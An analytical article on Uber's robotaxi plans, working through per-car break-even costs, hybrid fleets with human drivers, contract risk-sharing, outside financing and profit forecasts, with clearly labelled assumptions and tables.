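Uber had enough money for the robotaxis it expects to run soon. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was $2.54 billion, according to ABC Bourse, and its operating profit, excluding share-based pay and some other costs, reached a record 3.9% of gross bookings. Buying 2,000 cars at $75,000 each would cost $150 million, about 6% of that quarter's free cash flow, and Uber will not have to buy all of them.

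Uber has other reasons to save. It must pay for most of Delivery Hero in 2027 and has promised to rebuild its share buybacks. *Uber : les robotaxis en renfort face au ralentissement* (Tessier, 2026) attributes the strong third quarter to deliveries and notes that ride-hailing slowed. That slowdown could lead Uber to cut jobs even if it had no plans to invest in robotaxis. The savings could still help pay for robotaxis when the large orders arrive.

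Krishnamurthy also told investors in November that spending on self-driving cars, like spending on the rest of the business, would have to meet demanding standards. That suggests Uber wants to be able to slow its investment if the early services disappoint.

Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president and chief corporate affairs officer, was due to step down on 30 November for a job elsewhere, according to secwatch.observer. Corporate affairs usually includes government relations, so Uber has to fill or divide up her role while its partners seek permission to carry passengers in California, London and other places.

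## What a robotaxi must earn and who keeps the money (from 2027)

A $75,000 robotaxi that earns $15 a trip on Uber's network would need about 16 paid trips a day to cover its costs, on the assumptions below. Uber says its robotaxis often make well over 20 trips a day, so the cars could be profitable once the large orders arrive. Who keeps the profit depends on the contracts between Uber, the car's owner and the developer of the driving system. The companies don't publish the financial terms of those contracts or the profit per car, so many of the figures here are estimates.

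### One car for one day

Suppose an outside company owns the car, Uber finds the riders, and a developer charges the owner to use the developer's driving system. The owner pays some costs on every trip and others every day, even if the car stays in the depot.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | $15 a trip | Assumption, close to the averages discussed below |
| Uber's share | $3 a trip | Assumption: 20% of the fare |
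| Driving-system fee | $2.25 a trip | Assumption: 15% of the fare |
| Electricity | $0.70 a trip | Eight miles a trip, as for Waymo in California; assumes 3 miles per kilowatt-hour at 25 cents |
| Tyres and repairs | $0.80 a trip | Assumption: 10 cents a mile |
| **Left for the owner** | **$8.25 a trip** | |
| The car | $41 a day | Middle of Khosrowshahi's price range for the Lucid; assumes five years' use and no resale value |
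| Interest | $8 a day | Assumption: 8% a year on half the price, the average debt over five years |
| Insurance | $20 a day | Assumption |
| Cleaning, charging staff and parking | $30 a day | Assumption |
| Remote assistance | $30 a day | Assumption: one worker at $30 an hour for every 20 cars, 20 hours a day |
| **Daily costs** | **$129 a day** | |

The fare is the hardest number to estimate. Sacra's *Waymo trades fares for demand* estimates Waymo's revenue at about $355 million a year on about 500,000 rides a week, or nearly $14 a ride, though the two figures may not cover the same period. Uber's average was about $14.60 in the third quarter, based on totals in secwatch.observer's summary. That average includes deliveries and cheap rides in poorer countries, so an American city ride probably brings in more.

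Uber's 20% is lower than the 29.9% it keeps on ordinary rides, but Uber pays for insurance out of that 29.9%. For a robotaxi, the car's owner pays for the insurance.

The next table gives the owner's profit or loss per car per day at three fares.

| Average fare | 15 trips | 25 trips | 30 trips | Trips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $54 loss | $4 loss | $21 profit | 26 |
| $15 | $5 loss | $77 profit | $119 profit | 16 |
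| $20 | $44 profit | $159 profit | $216 profit | 12 |

The price of the car matters less than headlines suggest. At 25 trips a day, the car costs $1.64 a trip, while all the daily costs together come to $5.16. Cleaning, parking and remote assistance cost more than the car. Cutting the car's price by $10,000 would save the owner less than $7 a day, slightly less than one extra trip brings in.

Staffing a car with a safety operator for two eight-hour shifts at $25 an hour would add $400 a day to its costs. Even without remote assistance, the car would then need about 60 trips a day to break even, around twice as many as Uber's busiest robotaxis complete. Services that still use operators, as London's will at first, can't make money however popular they are.

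The example is also too favorable to the owner in some ways. The daily costs continue while a car is in the workshop, so a car that misses one day in ten needs 17 or 18 trips on the days it works. At 25 trips a day, a car would cover about 73,000 miles a year, or 365,000 in five years. If it wore out after only 250,000 miles, the cost of the car would be $2.40 a trip instead of $1.64, and more trips a day would no longer lower it.

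Small fleets also have higher costs per car. A depot that rents for $1,000 a day costs $30 a car if it serves 33 cars, roughly the average fleet in Uber's smaller robotaxi cities. If it serves 500, it costs $2 a car. This is one reason robotaxis can lose money today and still look profitable in a calculation like this one.

If robotaxis become profitable, riders may get much of the gain through lower fares. At 25 trips a day, the owner breaks even at a fare of about $10.25, so competing fleets could cut a $15 fare by nearly a third before losing money.

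Low fares also limit where robotaxis make financial sense. About 60% of Uber's ride bookings come from outside the United States, Khosrowshahi said in Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). Drivers earn much less in many of those countries, but a Lucid costs about the same everywhere. Cities with expensive drivers, such as London, Tokyo and San Francisco, are therefore better places to start than most of the cities Uber serves.

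### Why Uber wants human drivers as well

The number of trips a car makes depends on how many other cars are competing for them and on the day and hour. Krishnamurthy said on the same call that demand on Uber's network falls by about 45% from Saturday to Monday. Demand varies more within a day, and *Why Uber's Hybrid Network Could Win the Robotaxi Race* puts demand in the quietest hours at as little as 5% of the peak.

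The table below uses invented numbers for one city on one day. Each robotaxi can make one and a half trips an hour.

| Time | Rides wanted per hour | Rides by 200 robotaxis | Rides left for human drivers | Idle cars in a fleet of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 a.m. | 50 | 50 | 0 | 567 |
| 6 to 10 a.m. | 400 | 300 | 100 | 333 |
| 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 300 | 300 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 to 6 p.m. | 500 | 300 | 200 | 267 |
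| 6 to 10 p.m. | 900 | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 550 | 300 | 250 | 233 |

A company with only robotaxis needs 600 of them to serve everyone at the peak, and they average 18 trips a day. If it has 200 robotaxis and human drivers take the remaining trips, each robotaxi averages 31 trips a day.

The last cars added to a fleet do much worse than the average car. Going from 200 robotaxis to 400 adds 17 trips a day for each extra car, just enough to cover its cost at a $15 fare. Going from 400 to 600 adds only six trips a day for each extra car, and each of those cars loses about $80 a day. The 600-car fleet still makes a small profit overall, so its owner might not notice that it had bought 200 cars too many. Uber can leave those extra trips to human drivers, who cost it nothing when they are idle overnight.

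A robotaxi company with its own app could also stop at 400 cars. Its cars would be just as busy, but some riders would find no car at eight in the evening and open another app. Axios describes the same dilemma, in which idle cars cost their owners money while too few cars mean lost revenue and unhappy customers.

Krishnamurthy expects Uber to start with enough robotaxis to meet demand at the quietest point of the week, then add more once vehicles cost less and fares can fall. He said a future in which robotaxis provide most of the supply in some markets was "far, far away".

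### How good is the evidence?

Khosrowshahi told Uber's investors in February that, judging by public data, robotaxis on its network made 30% more trips per day than those on robotaxi-only services. Adding 30% to Waymo's current average of 18 trips per day gives about 23. That is lower than the mid-20s to low 30s he gave in August, but a robotaxi would be profitable at either rate with a $15 fare.

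Neither figure shows that mixing robotaxis with human drivers keeps the cars busy. In the example, a fleet of 200 makes 31 trips per car and a fleet of 400 makes 24, with the same riders and software. Uber's fleets are still small, so the claim will be easier to judge if Uber reports trips per car in Austin as its fleet there grows.

In December 2025, Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah, then Uber's finance chief, said Waymo's cars were busier than 99.9% of Uber's drivers, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*, an AI-written summary of his talk. If he meant trips per day or per week, this is not surprising. Uber's drivers and couriers average about 29 trips a week, and many work part-time, while a robotaxi can run day and night. A robotaxi that made 25 trips a day would make six times as many trips as the average driver or courier, even if it spent much of each hour waiting. Trips per hour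 on the road would be a fairer comparison.

Uber also wants to use the cars for other work when few people need rides. Khosrowshahi mentioned delivery and freight, which robotaxi-only companies don't offer. An extra eight-mile job costs the owner only about $1.50 in electricity and wear if the developer charges nothing for it, so even a low-paying delivery could be profitable. But people order dinner at about the time they want rides, and hardly anyone orders at four in the morning. Someone must also put the food in the car and take it out.

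### Keeping the drivers

The hybrid network works only if enough people still drive in the evening. With 200 robotaxis in the example, human drivers keep 4,600 of the day's 10,800 rides. More than half of their rides are between 6 and 10 p.m., compared with a third before the robotaxis arrived. As the work shifts toward the evening, people who relied on a full day of driving may quit.

Academic research on mixed fleets supports this worry. As UCLA Anderson Review explains, a platform that has already paid for its robotaxis will be tempted to use them as much as possible. If the robotaxis get the good fares, such as airport runs, human drivers earn less and some quit. Drivers can leave faster than the platform adds robotaxis, so riders wait longer.

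Uber could pay drivers more to stay. A bonus of $2 a ride would cost $9,200 a day in the example, about half of Uber's $18,600 share of the robotaxi fares. Higher peak fares could cover some of the bonus, but they would make the service less attractive.

The early evidence from Austin is reassuring. On Uber's call in November 2025, Khosrowshahi said that drivers' hourly earnings there had outpaced those in the rest of the country. He also said that growth in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was more than twice that in the rest of the United States, though he thought it was too soon to say whether robotaxis had caused it. But robotaxis were still a small part of the market, and the research suggests that problems begin when they take so many of the good trips that drivers leave.

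An Uber spokesperson said the company expects its number of drivers and couriers to keep growing for several years, Fortune (2026) reported. That seems likely while robotaxis make less than 0.5% of Uber's trips. But the total could grow even if drivers leave in the few cities where robotaxis become common.

### Who loses when riders stay away

Uber and the car's owner can divide the fare in several ways. Under a commission, Uber takes a percentage and the owner pays the daily costs. Under a fixed payment, Uber promises the owner a set sum, pays the costs of each trip and keeps the fares. Uber can also own the car.

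The table applies each arrangement to the same car at a $15 fare. The fixed payment is $150 a day. Uber's figures leave out its own spending on customer support, card payments and engineers.

| Arrangement | Who | 10 trips | 15 trips | 25 trips | 30 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% commission | Uber | $30 | $45 | $75 | $90 |
| | Owner | −$47 | −$5 | $77 | $119 |
| Fixed payment | Uber | −$38 | $19 | $131 | $188 |
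| | Owner | $21 | $21 | $21 | $21 |
| Uber owns the car | Uber | −$17 | $40 | $152 | $209 |

If Uber takes a commission, weak demand lowers its income, but it never has to pay for an idle car. This arrangement is the closest to Uber's existing business. However, an owner who loses money will add no more cars to the network and may withdraw the ones already there.

A fixed payment to a car's owner moves nearly all of the risk to Uber. At ten trips a day, Uber loses more on such a car than on one it owns, because the payment includes the owner's profit. In exchange, Uber doesn't have to raise $75,000 to buy the car.

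Uber could also pay by the mile, which would spread the risk more evenly. The owner would earn less from a parked car, but Uber would pay for the miles a car drives without a passenger. At $1 a mile, a four-mile ride would cost Uber $8 if the car first had to drive four miles to reach the rider. Uber would then have a strong reason to plan routes well. Poor route planning was one of Waymo's complaints in Austin and Atlanta.

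The contract also affects how Uber treats its drivers. On a $15 ride with a human driver, Uber keeps about $4.50 before paying for insurance. One more trip in a robotaxi brings Uber $3 under the commission, but $11.25 if it owns the car or has already promised a fixed payment. In the last two cases, Uber would gain most in the short run by giving robotaxis all the good trips, which is the risk described in the research.

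### What happens to Uber's margins

Uber's rides business earned 7.6% of gross bookings in the second quarter, or $1.14 on a $15 fare. To match that with a $3 commission, Uber would have to keep its costs to $1.86 a trip. That looks achievable for a large service, since the cars' owner pays for insurance. It would be much harder in a city with 30 cars, where Uber would still need local staff and permits.

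Owning the car looks far more lucrative in the table than taking a commission. At 25 trips a day, Uber would make $77 a day more from its own car, or about $28,000 a year on an outlay of $75,000. Returns that high seldom last, because they attract more fleets, which push fares down. At a fare of $10, Uber would earn $50 a day from the commission and $46 from owning the car. If Uber buys cars, it is therefore betting that fares will stay high and that the cars will be busy.

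A powerful developer could take the profit instead. If the driving-system fee doubled to 30% of the fare, the owner would need 22 trips a day to break even, up from 16. On the February call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley suggested that one company tends to take most of the market in technologies that need heavy investment. Khosrowshahi replied that car manufacturing has never worked that way. If he is right, competition should keep the fee down.

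These figures exclude Uber's purchases of shares in its partners. The Financial Times estimated those at $2.5 billion, which spread over 120,000 cars is about $21,000 a car, or 46 cents a trip if each car makes 25 trips a day for five years. Uber might recover that by selling the shares, or lose it if the partners fail. Some of the money also buys access to cars. Khosrowshahi said that Uber's investment in Waabi included a commitment that the first 25,000 passenger vehicles on Waabi's system would be exclusive to Uber.

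### Bringing in outside investors

S&P Global says Uber's partnership model was meant to leave the large costs and risks of developing self-driving cars with its partners. Uber now accepts more of the financial risk, but it wants to transfer the cars to other owners. Krishnamurthy said in February that Uber would buy some vehicles in the first few years and expected others to take over its commitments in time.

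Khosrowshahi said Uber was talking to banks and private equity firms, some of which already lend to its fleet partners. Those partners usually buy electric cars for human drivers, and he expects them to move on to robotaxis. Uber said in August that it was still evaluating how to structure such financing.

In a typical deal, investors might set up a company that owns 1,000 robotaxis and nothing else. They pay for the cars with $22.5 million of their own money and a $52.5 million bank loan. A fleet operator runs the cars, and the income pays first for charging, cleaning and insurance, then for the loan. The investors keep what is left, so they take the first losses if the cars are idle.

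The bank would want the right to seize the cars if the company stopped paying, but robotaxis are poor security for a loan. A bank can sell a repossessed ordinary SUV to almost anyone. A robotaxi needs its developer's software, remote assistance and permits, and without them it is a used SUV with sensors the buyer can't use. The bank would therefore want a promise that the developer, or a successor, would keep supporting the cars. It would probably also want insurance against a long suspension, because a software fault could stop all 1,000 cars on the same day.

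A five-year-old robotaxi may have no second use, whereas a hotel building can last for decades and switch to another brand if the first one leaves. Khosrowshahi's comparison with hotels leaves out this difference. The table shows how much the owner's costs depend on what happens to the car, with interest unchanged.

| Life of the car | Cost of the car per day | Trips needed to break even at a $15 fare |
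|---|---|---|
| Five years, then sells for $20,000 | $30 | 15 |
| Five years, then worthless | $41 | 16 |
| Three years, then sells for $20,000 | $50 | 17 |
| Three years, then worthless | $68 | 19 |

A robotaxi that becomes obsolete after three years costs $27 a day more than one that lasts five. Raising the interest rate from 8% to 15% would add only about $7 a day, so investors should worry more about how long the car stays useful than about the interest rate. At today's fares, a busy fleet could still cover the extra cost, but an owner whose cars each make 17 or 18 trips a day could not.

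The simplest way for Uber to attract investors is to promise them a minimum income. A payment of $150 a day for five years comes to about $274,000 a car, more than three times the car's price, because it also covers insurance and staff. Uber could instead guarantee only the resale value. At $20,000 a car, that would limit its risk to $200 million on 10,000 cars. Either promise would make borrowing cheaper, but Uber would keep some of the risk it wants investors to take, and could lose heavily on robotaxis it doesn't own.

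Investors will probably ask for fewer guarantees once they have a few years of records on repairs, earnings and resale prices. That is a good reason for Uber to buy some of the first cars itself. It would take the early risk and could then sell the cars, with their records, to owners who accept a lower return.

### The effect of 120,000 cars

At 25 trips a day each, the 120,000 committed vehicles would make 21 million trips a week, about 7% of Uber's current total. In the hybrid example, 200 robotaxis served 57% of the city's rides. At that share, Uber would need to put its robotaxis in cities that total about 37 million rides a week.

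At $15 a trip, the fleet would bring in about $16.4 billion a year in gross bookings. A 20% commission would give Uber about $3.3 billion before its own costs. If Uber made its usual profit of 7.6% of gross bookings, it would earn roughly $1.2 billion. Much of this would replace profit from rides with human drivers, so Uber's total profit would rise by less.

The possible losses depend much more on the contract. If each car got only ten trips a day and Uber had promised owners $150 per car per day, Uber would lose about $1.6 billion a year. That is more than a sixth of its adjusted operating profit, which was $2.3 billion in the third quarter, or $9.2 billion at an annual rate. If Uber took a commission instead, it would still collect about $1.3 billion a year before its own costs, and the owners would lose about $2 billion.

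If Uber owned all 120,000 robotaxis, it would also record $1.8 billion a year in depreciation, more than three times what it expects for all its assets in 2026. It would no longer have the small asset base that some investors value it for.

This is unlikely to show in Uber's results soon. If each of the 2,000 robotaxis it expects by the end of 2027 lost $100 a day, the total loss would be $73 million a year, less than 1% of operating profit. The costs should become visible from 2028, when the larger orders start arriving.

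### When Uber expects a profit

Uber's statements about robotaxi profits have changed little in two years. Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that Khosrowshahi expected margins on self-driving rides to take years to grow. In November 2025 he told Uber's investors that self-driving cars were "not profitable today" and that he did not expect them to be for "a few years". Taken literally, that puts profitability around 2028, when the cheaper Lucids and the first Rivians are due.

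He described these losses as normal for a new product. Uber first pays to build up supply, riders come as the service becomes reliable, and margins rise later. Motorcycle taxis and shared rides also lost money when they started. But Uber could stop subsidising a motorcycle service within weeks, because the drivers owned the motorcycles. It can't drop a five-year commitment to a robotaxi fleet as easily.

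Uber can comfortably afford losses on a few thousand robotaxis in the meantime, because its more profitable services fund the experiment. In its August remarks, Uber said that business customers' trips earn about four times as much as an UberX trip in its largest markets, before overheads. It also reported that profit from rides grew faster than bookings in the last quarter of 2025.

In February, Khosrowshahi added that the deals Uber was then signing would be profitable at scale at current fares. But Krishnamurthy expects fares to fall as robotaxis spread, and a fall from $15 to $10 would raise the number of trips a car needs from 16 to 26. A cheaper car would help only a little, so most of the saving would have to come from staff, insurance and the driving-system fee.

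Forecasts of robotaxi numbers vary widely. In 2025 Goldman Sachs predicted that the American fleet would grow from 1,500 that year to about 35,000 in 2030 and take about 8% of the ride-hailing market, Fortune reported. That requires growth of nearly 90% a year. The fleet has grown faster than that so far, and Waymo and Tesla alone have about 5,300 cars, nearly twice the 2,800 or so that rate would have produced by the end of 2026. Growth of 60% a year from here would be enough to reach 35,000 in 2030.

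Khosrowshahi has talked of 20 million robotaxis eventually. At 25 trips a day each, they would make 3.5 billion trips a week, nearly 12 times as many as Uber handles now. People would take that many rides only if fares were much lower, perhaps low enough for robotaxis to replace many private cars. Such fares would benefit riders but leave little money to cover idle cars or an expensive driving system.

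Sacra is more cautious about profit, and says Waymo must switch to cheaper vehicles and raise utilisation from about 35% to 55%. If trips rose in proportion, Waymo's average would go from 18 a day to about 28, close to what Uber says its network already achieves.

In November, Szumski kept Morningstar's estimate of Uber's value at $76 a share but rated the uncertainty "very high", partly because nobody knows how fast Uber will add robotaxis or on what terms. The driver shortages he describes could worsen those terms, because robotaxis added to cover the evening peak make only six trips a day.
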